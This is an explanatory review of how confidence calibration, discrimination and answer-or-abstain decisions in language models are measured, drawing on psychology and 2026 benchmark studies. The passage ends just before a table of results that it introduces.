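# Measuring whether confidence and decision-making are connected in frontier language models

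## Confidence, calibration and the decision to answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, give false answers as fluently as true ones. Someone who wants to know how far to rely on an answer can ask the model the same question twice. The first time, the user asks for an answer and a percentage showing how sure the model is. The second time, the user tells the model that a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four and "I don't know" earns nothing, then lets it choose whether to answer. Researchers score the first reply by checking whether the percentages match the share of answers that turn out right, and the second by checking whether the choice fits the percentage and the stakes.

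A model can report its confidence accurately and still make the wrong decision about whether to answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Asked in what year the painter Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra, the model answered 1961 with 75% confidence; the correct year is 1969. This error alone doesn't show that its confidence was inaccurate, since a quarter of answers given at 75% should be wrong. But suppose the model is right in exactly 75% of such cases, and the user now attaches the four-point penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point, answering loses a quarter of a point on average, so the model should decline, but it could still answer. Conversely, a model that claims 95% confidence in everything, and acts on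 it, makes choices that are consistent with its stated confidence even though that confidence is uninformative.

### Where the number comes from

The percentage in the example is stated confidence, a number (or a word such as "likely") that the model writes when asked how confident it is. Researchers calculate token-probability confidence from the probabilities the model computes as it writes. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers read off the probabilities of the answer letters. If A, B, C and D get 0.06, 0.72, 0.09 and 0.03, the total is 0.90, and the model's confidence in its choice, B, is 0.72 divided by 0.90, or 80%.

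A free-form answer has no single letter whose probability can be read as the model's confidence. One common method is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of the letter that means "true". *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) treats this figure as a raw signal that becomes a probability of being right only after it is rescaled on questions with known answers.

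Token probabilities and stated confidence both have known defects as measures of confidence. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of the models had been through instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and many of these gave nearly all the probability to one answer letter on every question. Stated confidence did no better, because the models relied on a few high values, which in the instruction-tuned models did not correlate with accuracy. These models are small by current standards (7 to 70 billion parameters), and the results may not carry over to larger ones. For the leading commercial reasoning models, researchers often have to use stated confidence because, as Mei and colleagues point out, the companies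 generally do not release token probabilities.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of answers that are right. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 80 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Discrimination is a separate property, defined as how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, describe a person who rates every answer at 50% and gets half of them right. This person is perfectly calibrated, but the ratings are useless for picking out errors. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe the opposite case, in which confidence is 100% for every right answer and 99%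 for every wrong one. A threshold between the two values would remove every error, but anyone who took the 99% at face value would be badly misled.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, if three right answers have confidences of 90%, 80% and 60% and two wrong ones have 70% and 50%, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance level is 0.5, and someone who says 50% every time also scores 0.5.

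Expected calibration error groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer at 80% confidence scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong, and lower scores are better.

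Calibration error depends on where the bin edges fall. Suppose a model is right half the time and gives 45% confidence to its right answers and 44% to its wrong ones. With ten equal bins, all the answers fall in the same bin and the error is 0.055. With bins one percentage point wide, the error is 0.495. Müller and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which confidence collapses onto a single value near the model's overall accuracy. The error is then low even though confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

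The Brier score needs no bins, and it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. However, it combines calibration and discrimination in one number. The person who always says 50% has a calibration error of zero but still gets a mediocre Brier score of 0.25, because their forecasts don't discriminate between outcomes.

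### The answer-or-abstain rule

Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost L points and an abstention earn 0, and let p be the probability that the answer is right. Answering then has an expected score of

p − L(1 − p).

This is zero or more when p is at least L/(1 + L). Answering and abstaining are worth the same at that threshold, and abstaining is better below it. Moon traces the optimal rule of this kind to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. The last column below applies the rule to the 75% from the Serra example.

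| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Answer when confidence is at least | Expected score of answering at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.50 |
| 4 | 80% | −0.25 |
| 10 | about 91% | −1.75 |

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, in effect set L to zero because a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both earn nothing. The threshold is then also zero, so any guess is worth making. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this grading helps explain why models still produce confident falsehoods after training meant to reduce them, much as students bluff on an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

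Their remedy is to write a confidence threshold t into the question. In the version Moon tests, a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which is the rule above with L = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 75% therefore corresponds to a penalty of 3. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third form, in which a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns nothing. All three are the same rule in different units, so readers have to convert the penalties before comparing them across papers.

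The rule only supplies an incentive. According to Moon, a model can follow a stated threshold and benefit from it only if it is allowed to abstain, applies the threshold to a probability of being right, and has and uses a good enough estimate of that probability. A bad estimate alone can make a model fail. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in answers that are right 75% of the time, and a wrong answer loses four points, which puts the threshold at 80%. Answering is the correct decision given the model's stated confidence, but because that confidence is too high, the model loses an average of a quarter of a point per answer.

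An engineer can compensate for poor calibration from outside the model if the discrimination is good. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024), researchers replaced a model's answer with an abstention whenever a score based on its token probabilities fell below a cut-off. They deducted one or two points for each wrong answer. For each model, they chose the cut-off that scored best on a sample of questions with known answers, rather than taking it from the formula, which assumes calibrated probabilities. This method can improve the whole system's results, but the engineer's program makes the decision, so the results don't show what the model would have done with its own confidence.

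### Monitoring and control

Psychologists had separated monitoring from control in people long before anyone tested language models. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided mental work into an object level, where a person learns or recalls something, and a meta-level, which holds a model of how that is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow back, which starts, continues or stops an activity. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. They also note that one can exist without the other, as in a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power to change it.

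In the same chapter, Nelson and Narens treat people's reports about their own memory as behaviour to be explained, much as a specialist in optics studies a telescope's distortions as well as its valid output. A model's stated confidence of 80% calls for the same caution, because it may or may not reflect anything that drives the model's choices. They also describe an experiment in which students were told to study each item until they were sure they would get it right in a later test. The students then recalled 49% of the items. The natural reading is that they followed the instruction but misjudged their own memories.

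Koriat and Goldsmith turned the distinction into a method by asking participants to answer memory questions and then volunteer or withhold each answer. In their model, a person retrieves a best candidate answer, assigns it a probability of being right, and volunteers it if that probability exceeds a criterion that depends on the payoffs. Performance depends on how well the probabilities separate right candidates from wrong ones (monitoring effectiveness), how closely the decision to volunteer follows those probabilities (control sensitivity), and where the criterion is set.

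People do change their criterion for answering when the incentives change. In experiments that Koriat and Goldsmith published in 1994 and reviewed in their 1996 paper, the option to withhold answers raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when a mistake cost as much as a right answer earned. The accompanying loss of correct answers, 3 points, was statistically insignificant. Other participants lost all their winnings if they volunteered a single wrong answer. Their accuracy was a further 15 points higher, and a quarter of them made no errors, but they gave up 13 points' worth of correct answers. Simulations in the 1996 paper show how much the gain in accuracy depends on monitoring. When the assessed probabilities are unrelated to correctness, withholding answers reduces the number of correct answers without changing accuracy.

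Monitoring and control can fail in three ways, and a hypothetical example shows the effect of each. Suppose a model has candidate answers to 100 questions, 50 of them right, and a wrong answer loses four points, so the confidence threshold for answering is 80%. When monitoring works, the model assigns 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 are right. When monitoring fails, the model assigns the same two percentages at random.

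| | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and control | Answers the 50 questions at 90%; 45 right | +25 |
| Monitoring without control | Has informative confidence, answers all 100 anyway | −150 |
| Control without monitoring | Answers the 50 at 90%; only 25 right | −75 |
| Neither | Has random confidence, answers all 100 anyway | −150 |

A model may have good information about whether its answers are correct (monitoring) but not use it when deciding whether to answer (control). It then gets the same score as a model with neither, although the remedies would be quite different. Researchers therefore need one measure of the model's confidence and another of how consistently its choices follow that confidence.

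This ambiguity appears in real data. In the preprint *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) asked 20 models after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal rate was 39 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 97% of its answers and withdrew right and wrong ones at nearly the same rate. Cacioli calls Gemini's pattern consistent with monitoring without control, but it is equally consistent with having neither, because keeping nearly every answer doesn't show whether the model had doubts. Cacioli uses "control without monitoring" to mean a blanket policy that ignores correctness, whereas in the table above it means choices that faithfully follow unreliable confidence.

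### How well calibrated recent models are

The best models of early 2026 state fairly good probabilities, but other models vary widely. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (*ConfidenceBench*, preprint, July 2026) put 200 unpublished four-option questions to 15 models three times each. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. A human tester scored 0.105, but this was one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, so the comparison is weak. Accuracy did not reliably predict calibration. The preprint's main example is that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, but the two models in question have the same Brier score to three decimals.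 The models with reasonable accuracy and Brier scores worse than chance are stronger evidence.

Other preprints from 2026 give a similar range. On a task of filling gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and higher errors for every other model tested. Not all newer models are well calibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported confidence of 90% or above for nearly all its answers. On questions with clean source material, those answers averaged 98.5% confidence, but 82.9% were correct. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same kind of question and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other text.

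It is less clear whether longer reasoning helps. Mei and colleagues tested models released between December 2024 and February 2025 and found that more reasoning made them more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5 had better Brier scores at standard and high reasoning effort (0.117 and 0.121) than at low effort (0.141). But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

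How much 16 points of overconfidence matters depends on the penalty for a mistake. Under the answer-or-abstain rule with a four-point penalty, GPT-5.6 Sol would gain about 0.15 points a question by answering every clean question in its top confidence group. With a ten-point penalty, a model that trusted its 98.5% confidence would expect to gain 0.84 points a question but would lose 0.88.

### Why the choice needs its own test

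When a person makes the final decision, they mainly need an accurate confidence number from the model. A doctor who reads "70%" beside a suggested diagnosis can weigh the risk and order another test. Servajean and Servajean contrast this with systems that act alone, where the model has to estimate its uncertainty and adjust its decisions accordingly, and reporting the estimate is secondary. Ordinary users may depend on the model's ability to adjust its decisions more than they notice, since few people ask a chatbot for a percentage. They see an answer or an "I don't know" after the model has already applied some threshold.

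Accurate stated confidence is weak evidence that a model's threshold for answering is sensible. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), the models' stated confidence correctly stayed flat as the penalty for errors rose, but the models also kept answering when the penalty far exceeded the reward for a right answer. However, the three models that Servajean and Servajean tested did shift towards the safer answer when the prompt described one of two answers as risky.

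An agent is a model that carries out tasks through software tools. If its designer knows about a risky step in advance, such as a payment, a separate program can elicit the agent's confidence and apply a threshold to decide whether to proceed. But a long task also contains many small choices that no one has listed beforehand, such as whether to check a file before editing it or look up a fact before relying on it. The agent makes these choices through its own decision policy, without a program eliciting its confidence.

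## Scores that separate accurate confidence from consistent action

Three invented models, A, B and C, face the same 20 questions. For each question, a model gives a candidate answer and its confidence, then decides whether to submit. All three give the same candidate answers, which are right on nine of the ten easier questions and six of the ten harder ones. A right submission earns one point, a wrong one loses four and withholding earns nothing, so the confidence threshold for submitting is 80%.

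| Model | Confidence on easier / harder ten | Submits | Calibration error | Policy consistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% / 60% | all 20 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 |
| B | 99% / 99% | all 20 | 0.24 | 1 | −5 |
| C | 95% / 70% | easier ten only | 0.075 | 1 | +5 |

A and B both submit 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so each scores 15 − 20 = −5, but for different reasons. A's confidence is perfectly calibrated, but A submits the harder ten questions at 60% confidence when it should withhold them. B's choices follow from its confidence, which is far too high. C is overconfident by 5 points on the easier questions and 10 on the harder ones, but still scores +5 because its confidence levels, 95% and 70%, fall on the correct sides of the threshold.

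### Comparing the choice with the stated confidence

Policy consistency, the fifth column of the table, is the share of questions on which a model does what the answer-or-abstain rule prescribes for its own stated confidence. It comes from RiskEval, the test in the preprint *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, which tells models the penalty for a wrong answer and lets them abstain. Write s for the stated confidence, L for the penalty and t = L/(1 + L) for the threshold. The rule is to answer when s ≥ t, and

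policy consistency = (questions on which the choice matches the rule) ÷ (all questions).

The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so it measures only whether the model's choices match its confidence. Model A follows the rule on the ten easier questions and breaks it on the ten harder ones, so its score is 0.5.

Policy consistency ignores the size of a mistake. With the threshold at 80%, answering at 79% counts as the same failure as answering at 20%. Normalised regret, also from RiskEval, corrects this. For a single question it is

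|s − t| if the choice breaks the rule, and 0 if it follows the rule,

and the model's score is the average over all questions. Answering at 79% now costs 0.01 and answering at 20% costs 0.60.

The formula follows from the expected score of answering, s − L(1 − s), which equals (1 + L)(s − t). Answering below the threshold therefore loses an expected (1 + L)(t − s) points, and abstaining above it forgoes an expected (1 + L)(s − t). Dividing by 1 + L makes regret comparable across penalties. When A answers at 60%, it loses an expected 5 × 0.2 = 1 point, so its normalised regret is 0.2 on each harder question and averages 0.1 over all 20.

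Regret is calculated as if the stated confidence were accurate. A's confidence is accurate, so its total regret on the harder ten equals the ten points it would have gained by withholding them. B's regret is zero, even though it would have gained the same ten points.

### Why overconfident models look consistent

B's perfect score is easy to get. A model, or even a three-line program, that always answers and always reports 99% confidence follows the rule until the threshold passes 99%, which happens only when the penalty exceeds 99 points. RiskEval's penalties run from 0.1 to 100, so the inconsistency would show only at the very top of that range.

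RiskEval's own results show the same effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the preprint averages the scores of ten models over penalties of 10 and above. The models' ranking by normalised regret is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by stated confidence. Qwen3-Next-Thinking had the lowest regret (0.025), with a mean confidence of 93.5% and a calibration error of 0.82. GPT-5-nano had the highest regret (0.368) and a mean confidence of only 51%, though its Brier score was the best of the ten. The models answered nearly everything, so their regret mostly measured how far their stated confidence was from the threshold, and Qwen's low regret is not evidence of good decisions.

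Researchers have to report calibration alongside consistency. They also have to vary the penalty, because a single penalty can't distinguish a model that follows the rule from one whose fixed habit happens to fit it. If A keeps submitting all 20 answers, its policy consistency falls from 1 at a penalty of 1 to 0.5 at a penalty of 4 and 0 at a penalty of 10. If C applies the rule, it submits everything at a penalty of 1, the easier ten at a penalty of 10 and nothing at a penalty of 100.

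### Consistency with whose stakes?

RiskEval compares choices with the penalty the experimenter announced. A model could have coherent preferences but not adopt that penalty. A's choices, for instance, fit the rule perfectly if A treats the penalty for a mistake as 1.5 points or less. C's choices fit any penalty between about 2.3 and 19 points.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) separate coherence from compliance by estimating penalties from the models' choices. They gave models clinical cases and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. Separately, they asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then estimated the penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained the choices, assuming that the probability of choosing an action is proportional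 to exp(−expected penalty). The data determine only the ratios between the penalties, such as how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case.

Their coherence score is the percentage of choices that have the lowest expected cost under the model's own probabilities and the fitted costs. To test compliance, they tell the model which costs to use, then fit the costs again and check whether they have moved to the target. Policy consistency doesn't separate these two results. The models they tested did better on coherence than on compliance. As with policy consistency, a high coherence score means little unless the model's choices vary, because a model that always answers is perfectly coherent with a penalty of zero.

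### The fitted threshold and slope

Another approach is to estimate the threshold a model actually uses. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, fit a logistic regression, which is an S-shaped curve relating confidence to the probability of abstaining. Leaving out other predictors, it is

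P(abstain) = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bs)),

where s is the confidence, and a and b are numbers fitted to the data. The b should be negative, since higher confidence should make abstaining less likely. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when s = −a/b, and this is its implicit threshold. The researchers call 1/|b| the policy temperature. A low temperature means a steep curve and an almost mechanical rule, and a high one means that confidence has only a loose hold on the choice.

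Suppose a = 6 and b = −10, which gives a threshold of 60% and a temperature of 0.1. The model then abstains 73% of the time at 50% confidence and 27% of the time at 70%. If a = 1.2 and b = −2, the threshold is still 60%, but the temperature is 0.5, and the abstention rates at those confidence levels are 55% and 45%. Confidence barely affects whether the second model abstains. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, the slope measures control sensitivity and the threshold is the criterion.

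The fit does not use the penalty, so it can't show whether the threshold is sensible. To check that, researchers have to state a penalty and compare the fitted threshold with L/(1 + L). The fit also needs a model that sometimes answers and sometimes abstains, so it can't estimate a threshold for A and B, which never abstain. Kumaran and colleagues dropped Llama 3.1 70B from their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. C does both, but any threshold between 70% and 95% separates its choices perfectly, so the data don't determine the threshold or the slope.

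Two features of this design make the slope easier to interpret. The researchers measured confidence in an earlier pass without an option to abstain, so that option could not have influenced the model's confidence. They also added question difficulty as a second predictor, measured as the share of 20 shuffled runs in which GPT-4o answered correctly. Without it, confidence might predict abstention only because both depend on how hard the question is for any model. Including difficulty also lets the implicit threshold differ between easy and hard questions.

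### Choices without a stated confidence

Researchers can also leave the confidence number out. Cacioli asks models whether to keep or withdraw each answer and calculates

withdrawal difference = P(withdraw, given a wrong answer) − P(withdraw, given a right answer).

C withholds four of its five wrong answers and six of its 15 right ones, so its difference is 80% − 40%, or 40 percentage points. A and B withhold nothing, so their difference is zero.

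A clearly positive difference shows that a model has some information about its errors and acts on it. This evidence is particularly useful for models whose stated percentages are nearly constant. A difference near zero is ambiguous because a model can score near zero by keeping almost all its answers, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, or by withdrawing almost all of them. DeepSeek R1 came close to withdrawing everything on five sets of tasks, where it withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers. The overall withdrawal rate therefore has to be reported with the difference.

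The score also depends on the threshold. At a penalty of 1, C ought to submit all 20 answers, and its withdrawal difference would then be zero even though every decision to submit was correct. The keep-or-withdraw question, as Cacioli describes it, sets no penalty for a mistake, so each model uses its own threshold. Two models whose confidence is equally accurate, and who act on it equally consistently, can get different scores because one is more cautious.

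### Scoring confidence by the decisions it would support

In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) define the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) using a hypothetical population of users whose confidence thresholds t are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A user accepts the model's answer if its stated confidence s is at least t. The user then gains one point if the answer is right and loses t/(1 − t) points if it is wrong. BAS is the average result over all users and questions. The University of Oxford's archive lists the paper as peer reviewed and accepted for the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026.

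Averaging over users gives a short formula. If the answer is right, a share s of the users accept it and gain one point each, so it contributes

s.

If the answer is wrong, the losses of the users who accept it add up to

s + ln(1 − s),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is −0.32 at 60% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%, and it falls without limit as confidence approaches 100%. A right answer never earns more than one point.

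Wu and colleagues prove that a model gets the highest expected score only by stating its true probability of being right. If that probability is p and the stated confidence is s, the expected contribution is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). Its slope with respect to s is (p − s)/(1 − s), which is positive below p and negative above it, so the maximum is at s = p. Overstating confidence lowers the expected score because it brings in users whose thresholds are above p, and they lose on average. Understating lowers it because it turns away users who would have gained. With p at 75%, the truthful report has an expected score of 0.40. Understating by 24 points lowers it only to 0.33, but overstating by 24 points lowers it to −0.16. The proof also holds if some thresholds count more than others, as long as each has some weight, so a hospital could give more weight to cautious users and the truthful report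 would still have the highest expected score.

BAS measures only monitoring, because it doesn't use the model's own behaviour. Its formula derives the users' hypothetical decisions from the model's stated confidence. On the 20 questions, A scores 0.45, C 0.43 and B −0.16. A scores higher than C even though A lost five points and C gained five.

Like the Brier score, BAS combines calibration and discrimination, so a poor score doesn't show which one is the problem. Suppose one more model reports 75% confidence on all 20 questions, and another reports 95% on the easier ten and 80% on the harder ten. Both have a BAS of 0.403. The first has no calibration error and no discrimination (an AUROC of 0.5), while the second has a calibration error of 0.125 and an AUROC of 0.70. Lowering the second model's confidence would correct its calibration, but improving the first would require better information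 about which of its answers are correct.

The best attainable BAS depends on accuracy, which matters when comparing scores across studies. Llama 3.3 70B got about 19% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA right. When Wu and colleagues recalibrated the model on this set, its BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.02. The scale ends at 1, but a model that is right 19% of the time and always states 19% confidence can't score above 0.02. A low score on hard questions may therefore reflect a lack of knowledge more than poorly calibrated confidence.

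The score's other property is that it penalizes near-certain errors heavily. Before recalibration, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same calibration error on SimpleQA (68.1% and 68.8%) and ranked their answers about equally well, yet Mistral scored −1.26 and Llama −2.97. Llama had more wrong answers with confidence close to 100%. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) warns that a single near-certain error can dominate the score. A wrong answer at exactly 100% confidence would incur an infinite loss, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, which limits the loss to about 8.2 points. A cap of 99.9999% would raise that limit to 12.8. For models that often report 100% confidence, the average score therefore depends partly on the cap.

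### Does confidence predict the choice better than correctness?

All the scores so far treat stated confidence as an estimate of the probability of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a preprint, questions that assumption. It compares how well the same confidence ratings predict two outcomes, whether the answer is right and whether the model later submits it:

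decision–truth gap = AUROC for the later choice − AUROC for correctness.

The AUROC for the choice is the probability that a randomly chosen submitted answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen withheld one. The gap is positive when this AUROC is higher than the AUROC for correctness, which means that confidence predicts whether the model will submit an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

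A positive gap is easily misread as evidence that a model's confidence carries information beyond correctness. C's confidence carries information only about correctness, yet its gap is 0.30. Its AUROC for correctness is 0.70, because some of its answers at 95% confidence are wrong and many at 70% are right. Its AUROC for the choice is 1, because it submits every answer at 95% and withholds every answer at 70%. Any model that applies a sharp threshold to its confidence will show a gap of this kind.

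Kumaran makes this point and adds a test to address it. The test subtracts from stated confidence the part that token-probability confidence can predict. If stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder is noise and should predict neither correctness nor the model's choice. If the remainder still predicts the choice but not correctness, stated confidence also contains something tied to the model's readiness to submit.

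The test works only if token-probability confidence captures nearly all the information about correctness. Kumaran regards this confidence measure as a partial reference for reasoning models, because their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text and the token probabilities come from a single point. Like the fitted threshold, the gap also requires some withheld answers, so it cannot be calculated for A and B.

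### Discrimination when tasks differ in difficulty

AUROC for correctness is hard to compare between tasks. When a task is easy for a model, the model has more evidence about each answer, which also helps it separate right answers from wrong ones. A higher AUROC may therefore reflect better task performance rather than better self-assessment. Servajean and Servajean recommend meta-d′, a measure from psychology that accounts for task performance.

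It starts from ordinary d′, a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of item apart. Suppose a model classifies sentences as written or spoken. It calls 84% of the written sentences "written" (the hit rate) and also 16% of the spoken ones (the false-alarm rate). Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Here the two values are about +1 and −1, so d′ is about 2. In the underlying theory, each sentence produces a reading on an internal scale, the two kinds of sentence produce overlapping bell curves, and d′ is the distance between the centres of the curves.

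Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. If the ratings separate right from wrong answers only as well as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5, meta-d′ is 1.5. If the model's actual d′ is 2, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.75, which means the ratings reflect only part of the available information. A ratio of 1 would mean they reflect all of it.

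The adjustment can reverse a comparison. Servajean and Servajean found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher AUROC when judging whether a text was positive or negative than Mistral Medium had when telling written from spoken sentences, but Mistral had the higher ratio. Across their models and tasks, AUROC rose and fell with d′ (rank correlation 0.9), which suggests that much of the variation in AUROC came from task difficulty.

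Meta-d′ has limits of its own. Its creators designed it for tasks with two possible answers, and its assumptions may fail on open questions, where researchers can only label each answer right or wrong. It also assumes bell curves of equal width. Servajean and Servajean note that recent work challenges the belief that the ratio is fully independent of performance on the task. And meta-d′ describes only monitoring. To study control in the same framework, they use the criterion

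c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)],

which locates the cut-off between the two answers. The model above has a criterion of 0. If a prompt warns that answering "written" is risky, and the hit and false-alarm rates drop to 69% and 7%, d′ stays near 2 while c rises to about 0.5. The model distinguishes the sentences as well as before but demands more evidence before giving the risky answer. This measure requires no stated confidence at all.

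### How noise hides a link

A model may state 80% on one run and 70% on the next, and submit an answer once and withhold it the next time. Such variation weakens any observed connection between confidence and choice. Psychologists describe it by reliability, the correlation between repeated measurements of the same thing. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of confidence × reliability of choice).

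If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities of the two measures are 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.30, or about 0.33. Even a true correlation of 1 would be observed as about 0.55. A researcher who ignored reliability might conclude that confidence had little to do with choice, when unreliable measurements had lowered the correlation. Repeating each question several times lets the researcher estimate the reliabilities, and averaging over the repeats raises them.

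The formula assumes that the errors in the two measurements are independent. The errors may be correlated if the model states its confidence and makes its choice in the same reply, as it does in RiskEval. Random variation in the model's reasoning can then both lower its stated confidence and lead it to abstain, which makes the link between confidence and choice look stronger than it is. Measuring the two in separate passes, as in both of Kumaran's studies, reduces this risk.

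Noise also affects comparisons between models. Across 20 models, Cacioli found a correlation of 0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.57) between the withdrawal difference and how often a model answered directly when it could have asked for a hint or declined. Each model took the tests only once, so the reliability of each measure is unknown. If both reliabilities were 0.5, correcting for noise would double the estimated correlation to 0.34. Cacioli therefore bases the claim that the two abilities are separate mainly on individual models that were strong in one and weak in the other.

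These scores come from small samples. RiskEval used 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam at each penalty, so a policy consistency near 0.5 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The withdrawal difference is less stable because it depends on the number of errors. If a model answers 81 of 90 questions correctly, changing its decision on one of the nine wrong answers moves the difference by 11 points. Nine or ten of the 20 models changed type when Cacioli shifted the classification cut-offs by five points.

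Ratings that barely vary cause a similar problem. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on one benchmark, it answered 100 more than 98% of the time. Ratings this uniform can predict very little, even if an internal signal guides the model's choices.

### How wording changes confidence

The way researchers ask for confidence can matter more than the differences between models. Wu and colleagues asked five models SimpleQA questions in four ways. When they asked directly for an answer and a confidence, Llama 3.3 70B had a BAS of −2.97 and Phi-4 had −3.63. When they asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each and took the most probable one, the scores rose to −0.25 and −0.61. Accuracy and the ranking of answers by confidence hardly changed, so the new format mainly lowered the models' stated confidence.

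Such a shift also changes policy consistency. If a new format moved B's confidence on the harder ten from 99% to 60%, B's policy consistency would fall from 1 to 0.5 even if its choices stayed the same. Confidence scales also affect discrimination. Servajean and Servajean cite work in which changing the number of points on the scale altered the ratio of meta-d′ to d′.

Smaller changes in wording seem to have less effect. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence, including stated confidence and token probabilities, on 11 models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. They reworded the prompt, kept the cases in which the model gave an equivalent answer, and measured how much the confidence changed. With most methods, it changed fairly little.

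However, most methods also failed to adjust their confidence when the meaning of the answer changed. Xia and colleagues show by simulation that the usual scores can miss this failure. Their simulated estimator bases its confidence on how hard each question is, without using the answer. It gave right and wrong answers to the same question identical confidence, yet its calibration error was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83. An estimator can therefore have good calibration and discrimination across a set of questions without using any information about the particular answer.

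Kumaran ran the test with a prompt that urged caution and again with a neutral one. Models abstained less often under the neutral prompt, so the abstention rate and any threshold fitted to it depend on the prompt as well as the model. The decision–truth gap for stated confidence still stayed positive in nearly every combination of model and question set, which suggests that the relation between confidence and choice persisted despite the change in wording.

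## Experiments that put a price on wrong answers

The most direct way to see whether a model acts on its confidence is to state a penalty for wrong answers, raise it, and count how often the model abstains. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, a preprint from January 2026, tests ten models this way, with penalties of up to 100 points. The OpenAI and Google models are small, cheap ones such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and the rest are open-weight. The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems).

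The prompt gives the scoring rule, then asks for the model's best answer and a numeric confidence in the same reply, with "ABSTAIN" as an alternative. It doesn't mention a confidence threshold, so the model has to work one out from the penalty. A separate model then extracts the answer and the confidence from the reply.

The models' stated confidence and abstention rate changed little as the penalty for wrong answers rose. Confidence should stay the same, since a penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right, but the models should have abstained more often. At a penalty of 100, a model should be about 99% sure before it answers, yet the models still answered nearly everything, including on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of their answers were wrong.

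The table shows the results on that exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The last two columns give the score per question divided by one plus the penalty, first for the model's own choices and then for the choices the answer-or-abstain rule prescribes given the model's stated confidence. Refusing every question would score zero.

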